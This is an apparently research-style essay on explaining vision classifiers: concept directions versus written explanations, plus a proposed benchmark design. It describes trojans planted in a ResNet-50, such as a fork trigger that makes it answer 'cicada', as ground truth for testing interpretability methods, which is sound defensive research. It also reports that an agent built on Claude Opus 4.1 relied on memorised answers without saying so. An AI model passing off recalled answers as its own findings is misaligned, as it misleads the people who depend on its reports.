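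As a practical test, the researchers suggest measuring how strongly label errors correlate with the numbers in the embedding. Grounding DINO is the best of the three labelling models by this criterion, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). But it has by far the worst result with the fixed rule, so the criterion is a poor way to choose between models whose correlations are this close.

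A concept direction's closeness to the model's computation is therefore a reason to trust the numbers we compute for it, but not the name we give it. If we can calculate the direction's contribution exactly, or confirm it with an intervention, we know what that vector does. The name can still be wrong, because it comes from the same fallible sources as a written explanation.

### Random words as class descriptions

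Descriptions in words have a similar problem. Averaging CLIP's scores over several descriptions of each class, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", slightly improves its accuracy at classifying images. This improvement is weak evidence that CLIP uses the described features, because random text can work about as well. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced descriptions written by GPT-3 with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m", and called the method WaffleCLIP. Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 58.57% with random text and 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

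Random text works here because the class name stays in every prompt. The name alone gives 57.3%, and averaging over many variants of the prompt makes the class embedding a little more reliable, whatever the variants contain. The finding explains the source of a 1.2-point gain, but it doesn't mean that CLIP could recognise a class from random words alone.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, showed this by removing the class names. On ImageNet, random descriptions then gave 0.08% accuracy, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Descriptions that a language model wrote for each class gave 11.65%, so their meaning helps, but not much. Descriptions chosen by the paper's own method gave 50.10%, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because the method first uses the class names to narrow the choice for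 each image to three classes. It also uses labelled images to pick the descriptions that best separate those classes in CLIP's embedding space.

Selection of this kind can make even random descriptions useful. Ma and colleagues put the class name back as a single separate prompt and let their method choose from a pool of random descriptions. The chosen descriptions beat the language model's unselected ones on six of seven datasets, scoring 66.1% against 63.0% on photographs of flowers. A description can therefore help to separate two classes without being true of either, so its success in classification is weak evidence that the model uses the feature it names.

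The same question applies to concept bottleneck models. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues replaced the concept names in an existing method, VLG-CBM, with random words. On bird photographs, the method came close to the original network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and checks for it only in images of those classes. A concept with positive labels in only one class is almost the same as the class, whatever its name. When De Santis and colleagues checked for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped and real names did slightly better than random words, provided that each prediction used few concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a standard baseline, which seems a sensible precaution for any method of this type.

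### Are sentences more useful?

If the purpose of an explanation is to help people decide how to respond to a classifier's fault, a sentence is better than a concept direction. Someone who reads "It relies on water in the background" can work out that they need to collect photographs of ducks on land, for example, but they could not work this out from a list of 768 numbers.

A written explanation guides decisions just as effectively when it is false. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision-language model that was asked what time of day a photograph was taken. It answered "noon" when the correct answer was "afternoon". Its explanation cited a clock on the building and shadows that suggested a high sun, but not the time on the clock. Three existing measures of explanation quality, which use only the text, scored this explanation 0.88, 0.98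 and 1.00 out of 1.

The researchers propose two measures that are harder to satisfy. For "visual fidelity", a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a VLM answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.5 here. For "contrastiveness", one hides the answer options in the explanation and uses a language model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

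contrastiveness = support for the given answer / total support for all answers

The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98, but also "afternoon" at 0.72, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57.

In a user study, people judged whether a VLM's answers were right without seeing the images, as a blind user might have to. Showing the product of the two scores next to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on one of the two sets of questions. It lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. No group in the comparison saw answers without explanations, so it does not measure how much the explanations themselves misled people. He and colleagues instead rely on earlier studies, which found that explanations can easily convince people of wrong answers.

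Labelling a score as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or simply the AI's confidence also made almost no difference. People seem to have used the number to decide whether to believe the answer. The number is useful for that, but it doesn't show what the VLM relied on, since an explanation could score high on both visual fidelity and contrastiveness and still be unfaithful.

Some written explanations include concepts that no vision model can detect in an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists concepts that language models wrote for classifying bird photographs, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". A classifier can learn a weight for "loud, rasping voice", but the score multiplied by that weight must come from something visible. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general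 lists of concepts gave accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than lists written by a language model for the task.

One advantage of written explanations is that false ones are easy to test. "It relies on water" implies that the model's output will change if an editor replaces the lake in an image with a lawn, and people who know nothing about embeddings can check the result. The argument for written explanations is weaker where it assumes that acting requires words. An engineer can remove a direction without naming it, although the unintended damage depends heavily on the formula used to compute the direction.

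People often need both a concept's name and its numerical value. De Santis and colleagues show a skin lesion that their model misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma, largely because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". A doctor would need that name to see that the evidence was wrong. Setting the concept's value to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis.

### What is lost in naming a direction

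Even a correct name contains less than the direction. A latent gives each photograph an exact activation, whereas the label "water" at best separates photographs with water from those without it. Latents for ripples, reflections and wet surfaces might all get this label. One can measure the loss with a round trip, by generating images from the label, as CoSy does, and comparing their activations with those of the original photographs. A simple measure is

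share recovered = (A_generated − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

where the three averages are over the generated images, random control images and the photographs that led to the label. Suppose a latent for ripples has an average activation of 10 on the original photographs and 0 on the controls. If images generated from "water" average 6 and images generated from "ripples on water" average 9, the labels recover 60% and 90%. The same generator drew both sets, so the difference comes mainly from the words.

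The remaining 10% could be due to the generator. One could test this by giving it detailed captions of the original photographs. If the images generated from those captions also have low activations, the label is not the main problem. Labels that are too narrow score well on the round trip, as they do on CoSy.

Published scores, including those for labels from steering, mostly measure whether generated images rank above control images, which ignores how strong the activations are.

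De Santis and colleagues measured how much example pictures add to a name. They asked GPT-4.1 whether each of 293 bird attributes was present in 25 photographs, and compared its answers with human annotations. Accuracy was 65.9% with only the attribute's name and 69.5% with 25 example pictures as well. Showing the photographs one at a time instead of in a grid raised it to 74.0%, so the presentation of the photographs mattered more than the examples. But the human annotations contain many errors, and these attributes already had names. Pictures would probably add more for a latent with no obvious name.

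An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that a concept's strength also matters. When they replaced MM-CBM's concept strengths with yes-or-no labels, ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.7% to 49.4%, even though the labels partly revealed the correct class. The detector that produced them had looked only for concepts associated with that class. But the drop overstates what a sentence loses by leaving out strengths, because the detector misses some concepts and MM-CBM had never been trained to classify from yes-or-no labels.

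Someone who wants a general picture of the model can reasonably accept that a written summary loses information. A latent's exact activations may not be worth preserving if its direction changes whenever someone retrains the SAE. The loss matters more to someone who wants to correct the classifier, because the word "water" does not determine which of the three water latents to remove.

### Direct comparisons

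Shi and colleagues also asked two VLMs, LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2, why an image belonged to a given category, and compared their answers with MM-CBM's explanations for 5,000 ImageNet images. The judges preferred MM-CBM's explanations to LLaVA 1.5's in 88.7% of cases and to Llama 3.2's in 65.8%.

Llama 3.2 judged the comparison with LLaVA 1.5, and LLaVA 1.5 judged the comparison with Llama 3.2. This prevents a model from favouring its own text, but the judge changed along with the competitor, so the difference between 88.7% and 65.8% is hard to interpret. Both VLMs are now old, and a current one might write much better explanations.

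More importantly, the judges were asked which description "has more informative visual concepts in this image". This wording favours explanations made of visual concepts. It was also about the image rather than the model, so a judge could answer without knowing that a classifier existed. The VLMs had not classified the images themselves either. The researchers gave them a category to explain, so they had made no decision for their sentences to be faithful to. The result supports the claim that MM-CBM's concepts describe images informatively, which is a form of plausibility.

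The only comparison that involved people was between MM-CBM and SpLiCE. They found MM-CBM's explanations more relevant in 55% to 65% of cases, depending on the version. Both methods explain images with lists of concepts, so this result doesn't show how such lists compare with explanations in sentences.

A fairer contest would measure which approach finds more of a model's real flaws. There appears to be no published head-to-head test of SAE latents against keywords from captions or prompted VLMs on this task. Existing work demonstrates one approach at a time:

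- *BlueGlass* (2025) found an SAE latent in the object detector Grounding DINO that is active on hands, and suggests that the detector may use hands as a shortcut. The evidence is the latent's top examples, which show what activates it but not whether it affects detections.
- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer influence one another, and automatically picks out those that the model relies on for a class although they rarely occur with it in unbiased data. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds.
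- *SpurLens* (2025) measures how much worse VLMs recognise objects without their usual cues. For Qwen2-VL, simple linear classifiers trained on the image encoder's embeddings showed a gap of similar size, so most of the problem seems to lie in the embeddings rather than in the language model.

The Qwen2-VL result is the most helpful for combining the two approaches. If a fault is already visible in the embedding, one could find it by searching for named cues, then look for a direction that corrects it.

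### Explanations as minimal sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues combine concept directions with the logical structure of sentences. They write concepts in words, turn them into directions with CLIP, and test which combinations matter by erasing directions from the embedding. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction whichever others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if it contains no superfluous concepts.

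Abductive and contrastive explanations show whether a classifier combines concepts with AND or OR, which a list of concept directions leaves out. For example, a photograph might show both water and webbed feet. If the classifier's rule is "water or webbed feet", there are two abductive explanations, {water} and {webbed feet}, and one contrastive explanation, {water, webbed feet}, because changing the prediction requires erasing both. If the rule is "water and webbed feet", there is one abductive explanation, {water, webbed feet}, and two contrastive explanations, {water} and {webbed feet}, because erasing either one changes the prediction.

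In one of the researchers' examples, {harbour} was sufficient for a classifier to recognise ships. A contrastive explanation for ships combined "bay", which had a positive strength, with "countryside", which had a negative one. Erasing "countryside" raises its strength to zero, which makes the embedding more like that of a countryside picture, so the method can partly express "unless it looks like countryside". Canizales and colleagues count how often each set of concepts appears across many images that get the same prediction. They report that a few short explanations cover most of the images and apply to new ones.

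Checking that a set is sufficient would normally take far too long. With 20 other concepts, there are over a million combinations to erase. The researchers avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. It is then enough to erase all the other concepts at once. They report experiments that support the assumption, but rules with "unless" can violate it. Suppose the score is

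u − 2t − 0.5

and a photograph shows both water and trees (u = t = 1). The score is −1.5, so the prediction is "landbird", and the correct abductive explanation is {trees}. Erasing both concepts gives −0.5, which is still "landbird". The quick check would therefore accept the empty set as sufficient and miss the trees. Restoring only the water would have given 0.5 and changed the prediction.

The results also depend on erasing one concept without weakening others. If the directions for "harbour" and "bay" overlap, erasing one weakens the other, and a set may seem sufficient or necessary only for that reason. The researchers tested three erasure methods, including their own, which finds the embedding closest to the original that is at right angles to every erased direction. This limits the change but cannot avoid it when directions overlap.

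An abductive explanation can contain only concepts that someone put on the list. If the classifier relies on a photographer's watermark and the list doesn't include watermarks, the prediction may stay the same even when every listed concept is erased. An empty explanation therefore suggests that the list is incomplete, provided the classifier isn't using an "unless" rule like the one above.

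## What a quantitative benchmark would require

There appears to be no benchmark that scores concept directions and written explanations on the same scale. To build one, researchers would need models whose dependencies they already know, a task that can test both kinds of explanation, controls to compare the scores against, and enough models to tell whether one method is better or just scored higher by chance. If any of these were missing, a false explanation could score well or the worse method could score higher.

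### A dependency inside one network

If nobody knows what a model relies on, a benchmark can only compare explanations with somebody's opinion. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) graded an AI agent's descriptions of language-model components against descriptions that researchers had published. According to one published description, a component of the model Pythia-160M attends to the previous token. But when they checked 150 new examples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with that description would have lost marks for what may be a better answer.

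Planted dependencies avoid this problem, but it matters where experimenters plant them. In the 130 models that Li and colleagues built to test SAIA, the dependency is in the rule that joins two networks. For example, if a bird detector depends on beaches, SigLIP's embedding contains the same information about beaches whether or not the rule uses it, and Grounding DINO's embedding does not affect the check for a beach, so an SAE trained on either network could not reveal the dependency. A fair benchmark needs networks that have learned the dependency themselves.

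In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 "trojans" into one ResNet-50. A trojan is a flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong output when a trigger appears. For each trojan, they altered about one in 3,000 or one in 1,500 of the ImageNet training images and then fine-tuned the network. Some triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley that makes the network classify the photograph as a bullfrog. Others are styles applied to the whole photograph. The most realistic triggers are ordinary objects, such as a fork. To create that trojan, the team took photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabelled them "cicada".

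Four of the trojans follow an AND rule, which requires both a trigger and a particular object. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but it should have no effect on other objects. To teach the network this rule, the experimenters also added the star to photographs of other objects and kept the correct labels.

The same network had four more trojans, whose triggers were secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how five teams tried to identify them. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and two teams found all four. One used TextCAVs, which apply TCAV to concept directions computed from words using CLIP. The other trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the network to give the wrong answer.

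This is the closest existing test comparing concept directions with other methods for finding dependencies inside one network, and directions did well. But both winning teams compared the trojaned network with an ordinary ImageNet network. This comparison filters out the normal associations of each class, and someone auditing a real model may not have a clean version to compare it with. Four trojans are also far too few to rank the methods.

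Trojans may be easier to find than real flaws, as Casper and colleagues warned in 2023, because the training that implants them tends to produce very strong associations. A benchmark should therefore also include dependencies that a network learns from skewed data, such as training photographs in which 95% of the benches stand on beaches.

Experimenters also have to decide how much of the network to train. If they freeze the encoder and train only a one-layer head for each model, they can use a single SAE for the whole benchmark. But every dependency is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, which gives directions an advantage. Training the encoder as well removes this advantage but requires a new SAE for each model. The benchmark could include some models of each kind and report their results separately.

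### Known truth without a planted dependency

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions for testing explanations in words. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others return a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, or measure how strongly a word relates to a topic such as road transport. An agent can try any input, and the experimenters know the right description because they wrote the function. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed a small region where the function behaved differently. None of the functions takes images as input, so FIND is useful here mainly for its lessons about scoring.

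For SAEs, the four-object collages of Fel and colleagues have known contents. There are twelve sets, each with its own list of 9 to 20 objects, and the SAE for each set had exactly as many latents as there were objects. The score for object j is

accuracy = max over i and λ of P((aᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of latent i, λ is a threshold, and yⱼ is 1 if the object is in the collage and 0 otherwise. With a very high threshold, the latent always counts as off. If there are c objects, that alone gives an accuracy of 1 − 4/c, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. On DINOv2, k-means scored 0.77 and TopK SAEs 0.81, which is much less impressive than it looks. The 0.94 for relaxed archetypal SAEs is clearly better than this floor. Averaging the accuracy on collages with the object and the accuracy on collages without it would put the floor at 0.5 for every set.

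Even with that correction, the collage test measures only whether a latent detects an object. It can't measure reliance on the objects, because no output depends on them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "identifiability" differently, to mean how closely SAEs trained with different seeds agree in their directions and activations. Such agreement can't replace a known ground truth, because the runs may share an error.

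A classifier's head already provides a partial ground truth, because its weights for each class are directions that certainly affect the output. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching direction in a dictionary aligned with each class's weights, where 1 is perfect. With 32,000 directions for a supervised vision transformer, the average was 0.29 for a TopK SAE and 0.50 for a relaxed archetypal SAE. This tests whether the dictionary contains directions for classes such as "duck", but not whether it contains the features, such as water, that the network uses to recognise them.

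### Checking that the training worked

A method should not lose points for missing a dependency that the network never learned. To check, experimenters can edit photographs to add or remove the feature and compute

effect = average of [score with the feature − score without it]

They should measure this effect in both the trained network and a clean twin, which is trained the same way but without the planted dependency. It should be large in the first and close to zero in the second. In FIND, a language model implements the functions about topics, so Schwettmann and colleagues ran a similar check. The functions returned 0.85 on average for words that people had linked to the topic and 0.08 for unrelated words.

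The trojans of Casper and colleagues varied a lot in how often they worked. Pasted pictures worked on 92% to 98% of validation images and styles on 82% to 100%, but the four ordinary objects with published triggers worked on only 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

If predictions are scored by accuracy, a correct explanation of a weak trigger can score lower than a useless one. The fork made the network answer "cicada" on 30.8% of images. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test images contain a fork, and the network never answers "cicada" without one. At that rate, it answers "cicada" 154 times. Someone who knows that forks trigger the answer would predict "cicada" for all 500 images with forks. They would be right about 154 of those and all 500 images without forks, an accuracy of 65%. Someone who always predicts "not cicada" would be right 85% of the time.

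Choosing test images so that they are split equally between the two outputs solves this. The true rule is then right about every "cicada" image and 59% of the others (500 of 846), for an average accuracy of 80%, while the constant answer gets 50%. Setting a minimum effect and discarding models below it would also be sensible.

The network may also have learned something other than what the experimenters intended. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their pasted pictures because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to sharp edges. If a model was trained on benches at the beach, the experimenters should test sand and sea separately. If only the sea matters, the correct description is "sea".

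### A task that both can do

One existing solution is multiple choice. Casper and colleagues showed people the pictures that each method had produced for a trojan and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Each method had 100 participants, and random guesses would have been right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time. Multiple choice works for any explanation that people can look at or read, but the result depends on how similar the wrong options are to the right one.

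In FIND, a judge reads a description of a function and picks the matching example from three, two of which come from other functions. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82 on this test, while the code it wrote for the same functions scored only 0.23 when run. Part of the gap is to be expected because code has to be exactly right, but a vague description is also often enough to rule out examples from unrelated functions.

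Predicting the model's output is a better common task because it needs no list of options:

1. Take photographs that no method has seen and edit them, changing the planted feature in some and other features in the rest.
2. Run the model on the edited images, and keep equal numbers with high and low outputs.
3. Have each method predict which outputs are high.

For a direction v, the prediction depends on whether the score z · v is above or below a threshold. For a sentence, a judge decides whether each image contains the feature described. Edited pairs like those in synCUB would suit this task, because editing can separate features that usually occur together. Images generated from the explanation itself, as in CoSy, would not, because each method would then be tested on different images.

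The task is unfair to sentences in two ways. The judge makes mistakes, which a dot product avoids. A direction also gives a graded number that needs a threshold, and choosing that threshold on images with known outputs adds information about the model that the sentences lack. The threshold should therefore be chosen on a separate set of calibration images, and those images should also be available for improving the sentences, for example by letting their writers revise the wording.

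Directions have their own disadvantage, because an SAE may split one feature between several latents, whereas a sentence can combine several features with "and", "or" and "unless". A fair rule would let a method submit up to about five latents and a simple formula for combining them. Sentences need a limit too, because a long enough list of possible features would nearly always include the right one.

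With a one-layer head, someone could also cheat by submitting the head's own weights w for the class, a direction that predicts every output perfectly but explains nothing. To prevent this, the benchmark should also test each direction on images without the object. In a bench classifier that depends on beaches, a beach direction should still distinguish beaches from parks when there is no bench. The head's weights should do worse on this test because they also respond to the shape of a bench.

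### Ceilings and floors

Each form of explanation needs its own ceiling, such as the accuracy achieved with the true description, and its own floor, such as the accuracy of a guess from the class name. An accuracy of 0.75 is excellent if the ceiling is 0.78 but worthless if the floor is 0.74.

The ceiling for sentences is the score that the true description gets from the same judge on the same images. Li and colleagues include such a ceiling in their benchmark. The ceiling for directions is the score of a supervised probe trained on images that people have labelled for the planted feature. If the probe predicts the feature badly, the network may not represent it as a direction, so a low score for an SAE latent would not be evidence that the SAE is bad.

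The floor for directions should come from random directions that go through the same selection. Suppose a method picks the best of 4,000 latents using 20 calibration images. Even if each latent had only a 50% chance of classifying an image correctly, about five would get at least 17 images right. Separate test images would expose such luck. But random directions can also do better than chance on new images, because high-output and low-output images differ in many ways and a random direction reflects some of those differences. The method should therefore be compared with the best of 4,000 random directions, chosen on the same calibration images.

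Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image, using images that contained the trigger. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector. In another comparison, pictures synthesised to activate inner neurons helped people less than pictures synthesised to activate the class output. A benchmark should therefore include methods that don't use the network's internals, so that we can tell whether using the internals helps.

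Explanations in sentences should be compared with a baseline of guesses made without examining the classifier. A language model that knows only that a classifier detects ties might write "It relies on men in offices", and that guess would look insightful for many real classifiers. To keep such guesses from scoring well, the benchmark needs unnatural dependencies, such as the fork that leads to "cicada" or the SAIA models that prefer ties worn by women. If experimenters draw the feature for each class at random from a list of 50, a guess from the class name should be exactly right about 2% of the time.

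Natural dependencies still belong in the benchmark because real shortcuts are mostly natural. The benchmark should report results for natural and unnatural dependencies separately, since a method that succeeds only on natural ones may be guessing. Unnatural dependencies also make image generation harder. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on a tie detector that relied on men, and biased SAIA's image generator towards drawing men or women. SAIA found the dependency every time, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, because it saw few images without them. People should check that the benchmark's own edited images show what they are supposed to.

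It can be hard to notice when a model is guessing. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested, could list the parts of one published circuit and their functions from memory, and could guess something close to the published account of another. It did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent, which made about 14 tool calls per component.

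Haklay and colleagues then mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Scores barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. The fall is good evidence that the agent used its experiments. Scores may have held steady before that either because the agent relied on memory or because it recovered the pattern despite the noise.

A benchmark can include a routine control that gives each method experimental results from a model other than the one it is explaining. If the method scores the same as it does with the correct results, the evidence made no difference. The organisers should also keep the test models private and train new ones for each round, so that language models can't learn the answers from published papers.

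### Errors by the judge

Suppose a sentence would have accuracy a with a perfect judge, and the real judge is wrong about the feature in a share e of images, regardless of the model's output. The measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, which means that

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5)

With a = 0.85 and e = 0.1, the measured accuracy is 0.78. A direction that scores 0.80 would appear to beat the sentence, although the sentence is the better description.

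Rescaling between the floor and the ceiling removes the error:

rescaled score = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The same judge also scores the floor and ceiling for sentences, so the factor 1 − 2e appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This works only if the judge is equally reliable for all three descriptions. A judge can recognise "sand" more reliably than "a relaxed atmosphere", so vague sentences would still lose some points, arguably with good reason.

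Using people as judges would be expensive, because testing one sentence per model on 400 images for each of 120 models would take 48,000 judgements. Language models could replace them but would need checking. When Casper and colleagues had CLIP answer their multiple-choice questions, it did worse than people. Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge descriptions of FIND's functions. It matched true descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4, and its judgements correlated highly with people's.

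*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested more broadly whether multimodal language models can stand in for people. In it, 14 models repeated five earlier studies of explanations, on topics such as film recommendations and rejected loans. The average rank correlation between the models' results and the human ones was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

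These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three things correlates positively with the right one half the time. On one of these studies, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a correlation of −0.5. In another task, the models classified texts so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their accuracy. None of the studies was about explaining an image classifier. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 responses, which recovered 93% of the orderings the same model produced on all its data. This figure measures how stable the model's orderings are, not how well they agree with people's.

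More useful for a benchmark is their condition for when a flawed judge still ranks two explanations correctly. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average human scores, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the judge's average errors. The order is safe if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

An error that affects both explanations equally therefore does no harm. This helps when comparing two sentences, but much less when comparing a sentence with a direction, because the judge isn't used to score the direction. In the example above, the judge's error lowers the sentence's score by 0.07, more than the true gap of 0.05, and leaves the direction's score unchanged. So a judge that is good enough to rank sentences may still be too unreliable to compare sentences with directions without the rescaling.

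### How many images and models?

Li and colleagues score each description on 20 generated images. For a method that guesses, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11

Random guessing would get at least 14 of the 20 images right (an accuracy of 0.70) about 6% of the time. Twenty images per model are enough for an average over 130 models, where the errors largely cancel, but they give little information about any single model. With 400 images, the standard error falls to 0.025. Each image should come from a different photograph, because two edits of the same photograph are not independent.

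To compare two methods, one runs both on the same models and counts how often only one of them succeeds. Models on which both succeed or both fail provide no information about which is better. Suppose method A alone succeeds on 25% of models and method B alone on 10%. Let s = 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 be the share of models on which they differ, and d = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 the difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of models is approximately

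n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

The two terms in the bracket are 1.96 × 0.592 = 1.160 and 0.84 × 0.572 = 0.481. The square of their sum is 2.69, and dividing that by 0.0225 gives about 120 models.

Testing the methods on separate models would be much less efficient. If both succeed on another 30% of models, their success rates are 55% and 40%, and each method would need about 173 models. With only 12 models, even a paired comparison would have almost no chance of detecting the difference. The methods would differ on about four models, and an exact test needs at least six differences, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% significance level. Twelve trojans in one network would provide even weaker evidence, because whatever makes that network unusual affects all 12 results.

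Results from methods that use language models or SAEs also vary from run to run. Haklay and colleagues repeated each analysis three times and still found substantial variation. A benchmark should average several runs of a method on each model and count each model once. Three runs on each of 40 models cover only 40 dependencies, so the sample size is 40 rather than 120.

### A specification

These requirements lead to the following design. The exact numbers are reasonable starting values and not established standards.

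| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Known truth | Experts grade explanations by opinion | 120 networks with trained-in dependencies, some with a frozen encoder |
| Check on training | Methods lose points for a dependency the network did not learn | Edited pairs change the output in the network but not in its clean twin |
| Mixed dependencies | Guesses pass as discoveries | Half natural and half unnatural, including AND and OR rules |
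| Common task | Methods answer different questions | Predict high or low output on 400 unseen edited images, half of each |
| Separate calibration | Methods choose latents or thresholds on the test images | 100 further images with known outputs |
| Ceilings | Judge errors or missing directions look like bad explanations | True description for sentences, supervised probe for directions |
| Floors | Luck and prior knowledge look like skill | Guess from the class name, best random direction, results from another model |
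| Test without the object | Methods submit the head's weights | The direction still detects the feature |
| Checked judge | Language models misread images or sentences | People repeat a random sample of the judgements |
| Paired comparison | Chance decides the winner | Three runs per method and model, with the model as the unit |

The organisers should decide in advance what counts as success, for example a rescaled score of at least 0.5. They also need a rule for models in which the ceiling is barely above the floor, because dividing by a tiny difference makes the rescaled score meaningless. Excluding all such models would bias the comparison against directions. The ceiling for sentences is low when no judge can recognise a pattern from a description, and directions should be most useful for patterns without good names. The organisers should instead report these models as a separate group,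 with raw accuracies.

To illustrate how a benchmark might score one model, suppose a teapot classifier gives high scores only to teapots on striped tablecloths. An agent writes "It relies on patterned fabric under the teapot", and another method returns one SAE latent.

| Source of the predictions | Accuracy on 400 images | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| True description, through the judge | 0.88 | 1 |
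| Agent's sentence, through the judge | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Guess from the class name ("kitchens"), through the judge | 0.52 | 0 |
| Supervised probe for stripes | 0.94 | 1 |
| SAE latent | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Best random direction | 0.58 | 0 |
| Head's weights for "teapot" | 1.00 | disqualified |

The latent predicts more outputs correctly, but the sentence gets closer to the best that its form allows. The sentence's rescaled score is (0.79 − 0.52)/(0.88 − 0.52) = 0.75, and the latent's is (0.82 − 0.58)/(0.94 − 0.58) = 0.67. Both measures are worth reporting, because raw accuracy shows which explanation predicts better as delivered, and the rescaled score shows how well each method did within the limits of its form. Neither difference means much for a single model, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02 and each rescaled score has a standard error of at least 0.05.

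On photographs of tables without teapots, the latent distinguishes striped from plain cloths with an AUC of 0.90. The head's weights have an AUC of only 0.60 on the same task, so they are disqualified despite their perfect predictions.

Both methods pass the threshold of 0.5, so this model does not affect the paired comparison. If the agent had written "It relies on wooden tables" and scored 0.55, its rescaled score would have been 0.08, and the model would have counted as a success for the direction alone.
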